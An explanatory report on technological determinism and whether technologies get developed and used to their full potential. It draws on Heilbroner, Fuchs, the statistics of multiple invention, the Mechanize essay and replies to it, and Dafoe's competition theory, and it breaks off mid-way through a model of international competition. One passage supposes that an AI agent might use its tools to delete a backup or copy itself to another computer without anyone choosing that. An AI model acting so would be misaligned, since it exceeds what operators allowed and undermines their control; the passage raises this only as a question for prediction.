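# Does technology push toward the full use of what it can do? Technological determinism, the technological imperative and advanced AI

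## What the thesis says, and the separate claims inside it

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars usually trace the term to the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). A related and more popular view, which this report calls the full-use thesis, is that once a technology exists, people will develop it as far as it can go and use it for everything it can do. People tend to assert this view in passing and seldom spell it out.

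The history of steam power can be used to argue both for and against the full-use thesis. In the first century Hero of Alexandria described the aeolipile, a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes from bent pipes on its sides, but nobody used steam for heavy work until around the eighteenth century. A believer in the thesis can point out that steam engines did arrive and spread, while a sceptic can reply that a wait of some sixteen hundred years is hard to reconcile with any strong push from the technology itself. They are probably arguing about different claims, which is also a problem in much of the literature.

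### Determinism and social constructivism

The modern argument goes back to Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. This left the question, as Smith put it in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), of how far and by what means a society's technology determines its political, social, economic and cultural forms.

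In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) split Marx's sentence into two propositions, that technology evolves in a fixed sequence and that a given technology imposes a particular pattern of social relations on the society that has it. Either could be true without the other. Machines could reshape society even if governments and markets decided which ones got built, and technical change could follow a fixed sequence without affecting most of social life. The view that technology is the prime mover of history requires both propositions.

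Heilbroner accepted the first with few reservations. He thought no society could reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity. His evidence was that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that advances mostly come in small steps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can say in general terms what technology will be capable of decades ahead. He said this fell well short of proof, and he put more weight on two constraints. A society cannot build a machine unless it knows how and its other industries can supply what the machine needs. A working steam engine needs large iron cylinders, cast with tolerable accuracy, and even James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Hero's device was an expensive toy, whereas an engine that produces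 power cheaply needs a metalworking industry to make its parts.

This is a good explanation of the sixteen hundred years as far as it goes, but it covers only the order in which technologies appear. It explains why the steam-mill could not come before the hand-mill, but not why it had to come at all, come soon, or spread to every trade that could have used one. Someone could therefore accept Heilbroner's whole sequence and still reject the full-use thesis.

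Heilbroner was more hesitant about the second proposition. The hand-mill needed craftsmen who could work at home at hours they chose, while the steam-mill needed operatives who came to a factory and kept to its timetable, with managers to supervise them. So a technology does narrow how people can organise the work. But it does not determine who owns the factory, since the Soviet Union ran on much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism. Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He also repeated a warning from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan about engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, when Japan also had women office workers but hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner called what survived these objections "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William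 James.

The main rival view is social constructivism, according to which interests, institutions and choices determine which designs people build and what they use them for. It took shape as a research programme in the 1980s. Its adherents describe innovation as a path that forks repeatedly, with different groups gaining or losing at each fork. Heilbroner's own essay contains a case they could use. Engineers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but the system didn't take root in either country because governments showed little interest and the market offered little reward. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high labour costs and no tradition of guilds.

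A determinist will point out that interchangeable parts did eventually spread throughout manufacturing. A constructivist will ask when, in what form and to whose benefit. Both can be right, because they are looking at different stretches of time. People's choices are plain to see over ten years in one armoury, but many of them make little difference to the outcome over two centuries and several continents. This is one reason the political scientist Allan Dafoe locates determinism at the large scale, where military and economic competition selects the societies that adopt effective technology. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, treat determinism and its social counterpart as two ends of a continuum. Most people who write on the subject sit somewhere in between, so the label "determinist" reveals little about what a person expects to happen to any particular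 machine.

Heilbroner thought determinism was a problem of one historical period, a limit that later users of his essay sometimes drop. In that period, markets and science had released technical change, but the means of steering it were still rudimentary. Under those conditions, new machines arrive and spread as if driven by an impersonal force. If he was right, the strength of the push depends on institutions, and it could weaken if the public gained more control over technology.

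The word "determinism" is itself ambiguous. Bruce Bimber, whose scheme StudySmart's *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism* summarises for students, separated three accounts that go by the name:

- On the norm-based account, a society takes efficiency or productivity as its goal and lets that goal override its political and ethical norms. Technology then looks autonomous because people have stopped asking other questions about it.
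- On the law-like account (Bimber's word is "nomological"), social norms drop out. Technology exerts a causal influence on social practice, and the laws of nature do the determining.
- On the unintended-consequences account, technology shapes society because its effects outrun what anyone planned or foresaw.

The three accounts have different implications for the full-use thesis. The norm-based account would predict something close to full use, but only as long as people keep the norm. The law-like account comes nearest to predicting full use regardless of what anyone values. The unintended-consequences account does not predict it, since a machine can have effects nobody expected even when people use a small fraction of what it can do.

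### Ought, must and will

The technological imperative is the doctrine that what can be done technically ought to be done, must be done, or will be done. The usual reference is Hasan Ozbekhan's paper *The triumph of technology: "can" implies "ought"*, which the System Development Corporation in California issued in 1967 and which scholars often cite as 1968. The subtitle reverses the ethical maxim that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan was writing about planning, and he criticised the habit of letting feasibility decide what should be done. He recommended that planners establish norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them, which he hoped would free policy from mere expediency.

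The three verbs make different claims. "Ought" is a moral claim, which no historical evidence could refute. "Must" usually depends on an unstated condition. A firm must adopt the new loom if it is to stay in business, and an army must have the new gun if it is to avoid defeat. Without the condition, the necessity disappears. "Will" is a forecast, and is the only one of the three that events can prove true or false. In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul quoted a remark by Jacques Soustelle about the atomic bomb that mixes the three claims: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Because the bomb already existed by then, the remark reads like a finding, but it could equally be an excuse.

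The writers whom people cite together as authorities for the imperative made quite different claims. Ellul complained that technology had become an end in itself when it should have been a means. Arnold Pacey, in *The Culture of Technology* (1983), wrote of "the lure of always pushing toward the greatest feat of technical performance" available at the time. This lure is a motive for engineers and their patrons. It could explain why somebody builds the fastest possible aircraft, but not why anyone else would fly in it. The media critic Neil Postman was concerned with users. He described the determinist position as the view that a technology's structure largely fixes its uses, so that its functions follow from its form. That would limit what people do with a device, but it doesn't imply that they will do everything the device allows.

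The clearest case of "will" without "ought" comes from the mathematician von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine about nuclear weapons, automation and control of the climate. What could be done, he wrote there, "is no index to what should be done". A few pages later he forecast that once possibilities of this kind become actual, "they will be exploited". (The more famous line, that technological possibilities are irresistible to man, does not occur in the essay. Lewis Mumford attributed it to him.)

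Von Neumann, unlike most people who make such claims, gave reasons. First, he argued that the parts of science and technology are so intertwined that permanently suppressing one branch would mean suppressing all of them. Second, useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. Third, a ban rewards whoever breaks it, so it would have to hold worldwide, and any authority able to enforce it would already have resolved the international conflicts that made the ban desirable. Fourth, prohibition is contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age. All four reasons concern the difficulty of stopping people who want a technology, so they have much less force against the possibility that few people will want it, or that those who want it will not pay for it.

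The rule that whatever can be made will be made is often attributed to Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography. But a sentence he published in 1963 is about choice: "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented." The designer Don Norman objects, in *You can’t predict the future by inventing it*, that even inventors cannot foresee the long-term effects of what they invent. If he is right, Gabor's sentence overstates how much control invention gives. Norman's objection doesn't support the full-use thesis either, because someone who cannot predict what an invention will lead to cannot predict that it will lead to everything it could.

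### Where the imperative has been most at home

The most careful early application of the idea was in medicine. In *The Growing Demand for Medical Care*, the economist Fuchs (1968) tried to explain why American spending on medical care had grown by about 8.0 per cent a year between 1947 and 1967. Rising prices accounted for 3.7 points of that growth, population for 1.6 and rising income per person for 2.3, while people's response to higher prices reduced it by about 0.2 points. This left 0.6 points a year unexplained, with 0.2 in the first decade and 1.0 in the second.

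Fuchs looked for the cause in the behaviour of physicians, who both supply care and advise patients on how much to buy. He argued that a "technologic imperative" influenced their approach. Medical tradition and training called for the best care technically possible, with the state of the art as the only openly recognised limit. A later article, *The Growth of Medical Technology and Bureaucracy*, added insurance to the explanation. Because third parties paid the bills with little control over how doctors incurred them, scientifically and technically inclined doctors used far more diagnostic and treatment techniques.

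The residual is consistent with an imperative but doesn't measure one. It is what remained after Fuchs subtracted several rough estimates, including a price effect based on his own judgement, and it would also include anything he omitted. His contrast with other industries is more useful. Car makers do not build the best car that engineering permits, because they would soon go out of business. They weigh each improvement against its cost and count only improvements that buyers notice. Parents know that a better education for their children is technically possible, but decline to pay for it. Dentists offer several treatments with their prices and let the patient choose. Even doctors often passed over a new procedure because they had not heard of it, did not feel competent to perform it, lacked the equipment, or had a patient who could not afford it.

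Fuchs could find only one other field where technologists had comparable control over demand, the military in a total war. He explained the resemblance by distinguishing technologic problems, which have a single goal, from economic problems, which have many goals that compete for the same resources. A nation fighting for its life has one goal, and so does a doctor with a dying patient. If he is right, people should come closest to full use where one aim outranks all others and a technical expert spending other people's money decides how much to use. They should stop well short where several aims compete and the user pays.

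### Four claims, and what would count against them

For the full-use thesis to be true as a forecast, four separate things have to hold:

1. What is possible gets invented (the invention claim).
2. What people invent, they develop to its limits (the development claim).
3. What they develop, they use wherever they can (the use claim).
4. What they use, they do not give up (the retention claim).

Here, "potential" means what a technology could do within physical limits, whether or not anyone has built or wanted it. If the definition included only what people wanted, an unwanted use would not count as potential, and the use claim would be true by definition.

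Each claim can fail while the others hold, and a low failure rate in each can produce a much higher one overall. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten possible technologies get invented, that people develop nine in ten of those to their limits, and that the other two claims each hold for nine in ten of the technologies that remain. All four claims would then hold for about 66 per cent of possible technologies (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). About a third would drop out, even though each claim on its own is fairly reliable.

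Evidence against the invention claim would be a device that nobody made even though the knowledge, materials and tools for it had long been available. Such cases are hard to find because there is no record of ideas that nobody had. For the same reason, simultaneous invention supports the claim less than it seems to. Three people inventing the telephone is evidence about the telephone only, and we can't weigh it against the inventions that nobody thought of.

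The development claim is easier to test. It fails wherever makers stop improving a product that engineers know how to improve, as Fuchs's car makers do every year. A defender could claim instead that people develop a technology as far as it pays. This is more plausible but much weaker, because what pays depends on wages, prices, tastes and law. Heilbroner noted that few people adopt labour-saving machinery where labour is cheap, and that slavery seems generally to have discouraged mechanisation.

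The evidence that counts against the use claim is a capability that people have available and leave idle. The doctor who owns the equipment but doesn't order the test is a small example. The historian Brian Winston points to a larger one when he argues that existing institutions limit a new medium's power to disrupt them. It also matters who leaves a capability unused and why, because ignorance may pass with time but a considered refusal may last.

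The retention claim fails if people who have a technology, and can afford to keep it, give it up without getting something better in exchange. The last condition is necessary because replacing a technology isn't evidence of restraint. A factory that scraps its steam engines for electric motors is still pursuing the same ends, with more powerful means. People are more likely to keep a technology when giving it up is expensive. A country that abandons nuclear power, for example, has to write off enormous investments, though it can do so if it has the political will.

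Evidence that inventions tend to arrive on schedule does not support the use claim, because invention and use are separate questions. For the same reason, finding a hundred unused features in a word processor shows nothing about invention. Much of the dispute between determinists and constructivists consists of one side presenting evidence on invention and the other replying with evidence on use.

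### How the thesis escapes its tests

In his 1955 essay, von Neumann also predicted that deliberate intervention in the weather and climate would probably come within a few decades, on a scale difficult to imagine at the time. Seventy-one years later, people seed clouds in some places, but nobody controls a region's climate.

A defender of full use could reply that climate control is only late, or that it was never really possible, since von Neumann himself named the prediction of its effects as the main difficulty, and prediction may still not be good enough. Either reply could be correct. But a defender who keeps both in reserve for every case can count any technology that people use as confirmation and any that they don't use as delayed. The claim then becomes "for every possible technology there is some date by which people will use it fully", which no observation, however late, can contradict.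 It also doesn't help anyone decide what to expect in the next ten years.

Anyone who says that the use of a technology is delayed should name the obstacle and predict that use will follow within a stated period once the obstacle is gone. Heilbroner's account of the steam engine roughly meets this standard, though he had the advantage of hindsight. The obstacle was metalworking, and engines spread within a few generations once workshops could make a good enough cylinder. An account that names lack of interest as the obstacle does not meet the standard, because the thesis would then mean only that people will use a technology once they want to, which no constructivist would deny.

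Any count also has to include the failures. Michael Shallis, who believed in 1984 that people generally pursued technical possibilities for their own sake, granted in the same passage that countless inventions are never adopted and fade away. Histories of technology mostly cover the machines that survived, so a reader who generalises from them will overestimate how often a technical possibility is realised.

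### Why AI adds a further question

People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". All four claims apply to AI much as they apply to steam. It is uncertain whether companies will build what they could and whether customers will use what they can buy.

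A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developers train it on very large amounts of data, and it can then write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files. An agent asked to fix a software fault might read the code, search for similar faults, change a file and run a test, without a person choosing each step.

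Whether a steam-mill ends up doing what it can do depends entirely on people, because it grinds only when a miller sets it going. An AI agent's operator gives it a task and some tools, but the system's own processing then selects the actions. The tools that let it repair a file might also let it delete a backup or copy itself to another computer, possibilities the operator may never have considered. The agent could therefore use an ability that nobody chose to use, or fail to use one that the operator wanted used. The record of how people adopted looms, telephones and X-ray machines helps predict what developers will build and what customers will take up. It is of very little help in predicting which abilities an agent will use once it is running, so that question needs separate evidence.

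## Whether inventions arrive as soon as they are possible

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the invention claim an unusually blunt defence, contending that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they also argue that full automation of human work is inevitable. Their account of how inventions arise could be right even if that conclusion is wrong.

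The account uses the idea of a technology tree, a diagram that links each technology to the earlier ones it depends on. Barnett and colleagues argue that physics and economic incentives fix the tree's shape, and that people "discovered, not forged" it. As evidence, they note that separate inventors often produce the same device at about the same time, that societies with no contact have built similar things, and that OpenAI trained its model GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power for it became available.

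### What depends on what

Few people dispute that technologies depend on earlier ones. The entrepreneur Drago accepts this in *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay. However, as with Heilbroner's steam-mill, a prerequisite sets only the earliest possible date. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses. Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by the end of the thirteenth century, but the first telescope on record dates from 1608. Early lenses may have been too poor for telescopes, which would shorten the real gap.

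Technology trees became popular through games, first the 1980 board game *Civilization* and then Sid Meier's 1991 computer game. In the magazine Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes how he tried to draw one from actual history. His tree contains more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 connections, which he took mainly from Wikipedia. Some connections are requirements, but others only show where someone got an idea. For example, the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the rotating mechanism of Samuel Colt's revolver for a camera to photograph the transit of Venus in 1874. Janssen's camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera.

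A film camera doesn't need a handgun, so inventors could have reached it by another route. If Fortier-Dubois removed every unnecessary connection like this one, the remaining connections would be closer to the fixed structure that Barnett and colleagues have in mind, but they would also allow inventions to appear in many more orders.

His tree also contains some long waits. Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after mechanical clocks appeared in Europe. Like any historical record, the tree also omits devices that nobody ever made. Fortier-Dubois says it cannot be used to predict the next big technology.

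### Multiple discovery

Multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention, is stronger evidence. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's filed a caveat, a notice of an unfinished invention, for an almost identical design. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937.

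Sociologists have collected such cases for a century. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once, or singletons, are the exceptions that need explaining. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he noted that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when Cavendish died and that other scientists later made them again.

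Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's remark about singletons but leave out a condition he attached to the general idea. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries seem to become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Knowledge and tools are parts of the technology tree, but attention depends on what people care about and who pays them, so accepting this condition means accepting most of what a constructivist argues.

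It is also hard to establish that two inventors worked independently. Heleo's account of the telephone covers the dispute over the writer Seth Shulman's claim that Bell saw Gray's drawings. Thomas Hancock apparently began work on vulcanised rubber after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's, though he sometimes gets credit for inventing it independently.

The larger problem is that a list of multiples can't show how common they are. Measuring that requires starting with a list of inventions compiled for another reason and then looking for rivals. The engineer and writer Brian Potter did this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, using about 190 major inventions from Wikipedia's timeline for 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them (55 per cent) he found some other plausible effort, by a generous standard that included written descriptions of mechanisms that could have worked. For 72 (38 per cent)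 there was more than one success or near-success. The rates barely varied over the period or between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions. These figures are high, but well short of the claim by the legal scholar Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that two or more teams invented "almost all" significant technologies at nearly the same time.

### Counting the inventions nobody made

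The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered an analogy for these counts in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). A thousand blindfolded people each reach up once into a tree with a thousand apples and grab one at random. Some apples get one hand, some get two or three, and some get none. The apples are possible inventions and the hands are inventors, so an apple with two or more hands on it is a multiple. The psychologist Simonton later made this kind of chance the primary cause in his theory of scientific creativity, with genius, logic and the spirit of the age helping or hindering it.

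The Poisson distribution gives the expected numbers. If a possible invention has λ independent inventors on average, the probability that exactly *k* people make it is λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!, so the probability that nobody makes it is e^(−λ).

When λ is 1, about 37 per cent of possible inventions have no inventor, another 37 per cent have exactly one, and 26 per cent have two or more. Historians see only the 63 per cent that somebody made, so multiples are about 42 per cent of the inventions they see (26.4 divided by 63.2), even though more than a third of possible inventions were never made. When λ is 3, only about 5 per cent of possible inventions go unmade, and multiples are about 84 per cent of those made.

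For Price's tree, where λ is 1, the formula predicts that out of a thousand apples, 184 will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four. Merton's collection had 179 pairs, 51 triples and 17 quadruples. The match proves little about the true value of λ, because nobody knows how many apples there are. But it shows that a record very like Merton's can come from a process that leaves 368 of the thousand apples untouched. Applied to Potter's counts, the same formula gives a λ of roughly 0.9 if we count only successes and near-successes, and 1.4 if we count every effort. With those values, between about a quarter and two-fifths of comparable inventions would have gone unmade.

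Even that estimate assumes that every possible invention is equally likely to attract an inventor. Suppose instead that nobody ever looks for half of them, while the other half attract three inventors each on average:

| Inventors per possible invention | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 on average | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
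| 3 on average | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 0 for half, 3 on average for the rest | 52% | 7% | 40% | 84% |

The bottom two rows would leave identical histories of invention, with more than one inventor for 84 per cent of known inventions, even though people have found almost everything in one case and missed more than half in the other. Collecting more examples like Bell and Gray could not distinguish the two cases, because every example comes from the part of the tree where people were looking.

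A determinist can fairly reply that λ grows with time. If each possible invention attracts one inventor per generation on average, after three generations λ is 3 and only 5 per cent remain uninvented. Provided that people keep looking, the model therefore gives more support to the claim that inventions arrive sooner or later than to the claim that they arrive as soon as they are possible.

How long "later" might be depends on the yearly rate of independent discovery. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, pieces this together from several studies. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumed that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and so put the risk at about 2.5 per cent per project. The figure was similar in a near-complete register of protein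 structures, where two teams had independently solved 2.9 per cent of the structures. It was far lower in American patent disputes, at about 0.02 per cent of applications.

Suppose a researcher abandons an idea, and the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is then between 54 and 67 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it is 12 per cent. Clancy thinks a rate of about 10 per cent is plausible for ideas whose importance people can see in advance, since these attract many more researchers. The most popular group of proteins in the register drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

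This probably explains most of the gap between Clancy's low rates and Potter's high ones, because Potter looked only at inventions that turned out to be important. Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people will be working on them. Potter doubts that this is much of a risk, because his list includes some inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiples was still high. He admits that this is weak evidence unless someone separates those inventions from the rest.

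### How long inventions wait

Potter also tried to measure the delay directly. He asked Claude, an AI model, to estimate two dates for each of 166 major inventions, the earliest at which it was plausible and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward. In his results, which the blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces at length, the plausible date fell within fifty years of the actual one for 64 per cent of the inventions, and the straightforward date did for 90 per cent. But 30 inventions came more than a century after they became plausible, and eight of those came more than a thousand years after.

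Many of the long waits have an explanation. Hypodermic needles had little use until there was something like morphine to inject. John Loud's 1888 ballpoint pen could have been invented much earlier, but it wrote badly. A good one needed precise manufacturing that was not available until the 1930s, when László Bíró used it. Potter found no such explanation for the safety pin, the hot-blast furnace or Thomas Blanchard's lathe for copying irregular shapes. As far as he could tell, they would have been useful earlier and nobody had thought of them.

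The waits also shortened. Of the 30 inventions that were delayed by more than a century, 29 appeared before 1900. Three-quarters of the inventions made after 1900 appeared no more than ten years after their straightforward date. This is the best evidence for the invention claim in modern conditions, but it is not very solid. Potter calls the dates an AI's best guess. His list also includes only inventions that eventually appeared, so it leaves out anything that became possible in 1920 and has still not been invented.

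The two years between affordable computing power and GPT-4 fit the modern pattern. However, GPT-4 was a larger and improved version of a kind of model OpenAI had already built, so the short gap mostly shows how quickly a well-funded company used the chips it could get. Drago adds that GPT-4 depended on earlier decisions that no market required. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, when it would probably have profited more by keeping it secret, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He believes such choices brought advanced AI forward by decades. That is a guess, but the evidence from Barnett and colleagues does not rule it out, because it covers only the last two years before GPT-4.

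### Societies that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of Europe and the Americas had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish still had in common, including irrigation, terraced fields, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and compare this with biology, where vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

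A list of similarities has the same weakness as a list of multiples, because nobody has counted the differences. The Aztecs had no iron tools, ocean-going ships or carts. Drago puts the most emphasis on the lack of carts. Mesoamericans knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys but did not use it for transport. The Maya even built raised and paved roads, one of which ran almost straight for over sixty miles.

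The usual explanation is that the region had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows and handcarts, and that the Incas loaded cargo on llamas' backs even though llamas can pull carts. His reply is reasonable, but a llama may still be more useful carrying a pack on a steep mountain path.

The Mesoamerican wheel is mainly evidence against the use claim, because somebody there did invent the wheel, and Barnett and colleagues could add it to their list of multiples. Drago's examples of lost techniques count more directly against the invention claim. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything of similar complexity again until the fourteenth century at the earliest. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. If societies reliably invented things once they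 reached the general level needed to make them, somebody should have reinvented both much sooner.

Maas, in *No True Scotland*, examines several definitions of a "proper" technological civilisation and finds none that justifies excluding the awkward cases. If a civilisation is defined as a society with monumental architecture, roads and a standing army, it is circular to claim that all civilisations converged on them. Judging societies by what survives favours those that built in stone. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, but they burned to the ground.

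Maas argues that unusual societies should count as evidence until someone gives a specific reason to discount them. The most tempting test for discounting a society is whether it was on the way to the industrial revolution, but he objects that this test doesn't settle which earlier technologies mattered, because historians disagree about what caused the revolution. Coal, population, printing and a "culture of improvement" all have supporters. He grants that recent societies more like our own are a better guide to modern technology.

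Clancy describes research on a more recent separation, the First World War, which cut scientists in the two alliances off from each other's journals and conferences. The share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent, and judging by the titles of their papers, scientists on the two sides worked on less and less similar subjects until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar problems.

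These were modern, well-staffed communities working with largely the same prior knowledge, and they still went in different directions. Clancy is cautious about this evidence because it's unclear whether either side missed many of the most important results. It may also apply less well to technology, since mathematicians may be freer to follow their own interests than engineers with customers.

### The determinist's answer

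A determinist can still attribute the missing inventions to a lack of materials, different needs or weak competition. Barnett and colleagues allow for this, since they claim only that societies converge when they face similar problems and resource constraints.

The most convincing explanation for a late invention is that suitable materials were lacking, because historians can check it. It explains the delay for the ballpoint pen and the steam engine, but only partly for the cart. It doesn't explain the hourglass well unless someone can show that Roman glass was unsuitable.

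Saying that nobody yet needed an invention is a weaker defence. It seems fair for barbed wire, which ranchers had little use for until they wanted to enclose very large areas of grazing land. But without separate evidence that the need was missing, it amounts to saying that people weren't interested. It also doesn't explain the lack of wheeled transport in Mesoamerica, where people certainly needed to move heavy loads.

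The appeal to competition is the largest concession. Drago himself says that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states because they lacked the sort of competition that produces them. Heilbroner, who had tied determinism to one historical period, similarly attributed the more predictable path of technology under capitalism to an "economic force field" in a later essay that Maas quotes. If they are right, a society's rivals and markets cause much of what Barnett and colleagues attribute to the tree itself, and where there is little rivalry, an invention can be possible for a very long time before anyone makes it.

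We can still make the narrower claim that when many capable people are looking for something and have the means to make it, one of them will usually find it within a few decades. AI developers now meet those conditions for any ability that they expect customers or governments to pay for. The history of multiple discovery gives no reason to expect that abilities nobody is looking for will arrive early.

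## How competition pushes people to adopt what works

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that a society is free to make little use of a technology only until a rival appears who uses it better. He explained this theory in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and runs a podcast. Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe's answer is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The Mesoamericans, who kept the wheel for toys, faced no such competition for centuries because none of their neighbours had carts.

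### Selection among societies

In Dafoe's account, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, societies at first respond to a new technology in different ways. Some take it up, while others ignore it, ban it or use it for something minor. Ideas, tastes and local politics decide which, much as constructivists say. But if one society gains wealth or firepower from the technology, its neighbours feel the effects through trade, threats or war. They can then copy it or lose land, customers and people to societies that have it, and the technology spreads either way. Over many rounds, societies that started out very different converge on whatever gave the advantage, even if none of them wanted to.

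Competition resembles natural selection, except that people can look ahead. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its flaws without crashing an aeroplane. Similarly, a government can imagine losing a war and reform before anyone invades. Because wars are rare, the theory depends on this foresight, but that also makes it harder to test. A government that builds railways in peacetime might fear its neighbour or simply admire it, and Dafoe concedes that imitation and status make most historical cases hard to interpret.

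Dafoe's clearest example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, kept the samurai at the top of society. He says they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the skill. Some historians think this exaggerates how far guns disappeared. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan sent people abroad to learn Western industry. By the Second World War it was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

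Japan made a choice that held for two centuries, but foreigners decided when it ended. The sea probably explains much of the delay. A society on the Asian steppe, with armed neighbours on every side, would have had far less time.

The theory becomes circular if "effective" technology just means whatever the surviving societies had, because convergence on effective technology is then true by definition. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns military historians about a related habit of slipping into determinism without noticing, particularly when they write about military revolutions. The example of Perry's visit avoids the circularity because everyone on the shore could see what the cannon did before anyone knew how Japan would respond.

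### Where the theory applies

Dafoe thinks competition explains only some outcomes, depending mainly on the scale at which they are studied. Scale also divided determinists and constructivists over interchangeable parts. Dafoe compares the two camps to scientists studying water. Some correctly explain ripples by wind or thrown stones, but they would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water rises and falls with the Moon, even if the colleague cannot yet explain why. The tide stands for large-scale patterns in technological change, and Dafoe proposes competition as their cause.

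A second condition is that the pressure must outweigh what people would otherwise prefer. Britain long kept many small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited British ideas of local democracy. It moved towards a national grid when the strain of a world war made the local system too expensive. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, which should leave societies more room to choose than Japan had in 1853. He adds that fear of losing ground to an adversary still moves governments to reform.

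Competition also acts only on differences that affect who wins. It can explain why countries with cannon defeat countries without them, but it gives no country a reason to use cannon for everything a cannon can do. Dafoe's theory therefore supports the use claim only for uses that bring wealth or power.

Finally, Dafoe's doctoral thesis placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a way of life that helps a society win wars and compete economically may exhaust the land it depends on. If every society has adopted that way of life by the time this happens, none will be left to show an alternative.

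### A test over two centuries

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested a narrower version of the idea, that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. They observe that most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and that established firms lobby governments to keep it out. A government that fears its rivals has a reason to overrule those firms.

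Their formal model has a government, firms that dislike the new technology and consumers who want it. The government chooses a level of support, *s*, between 0 (blocking the technology) and 1 (full support), and both groups reward it based on its choice. With probability *p*, the country then gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength is drawn at random from between −γ and γ. If their strengths are far apart, the weaker state backs down. If they are close, both escalate, and more technology improves the country's chance of winning.

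Milner and Solstad define the competitiveness of the international system as τ = *p*/γ and prove that the government's chosen *s* rises with τ. When γ is small, a randomly chosen rival is more likely to be close in strength to the country, so a little extra technology is more likely to decide the dispute. The firms also suffer if their country loses, so their opposition weakens as the world becomes more dangerous.

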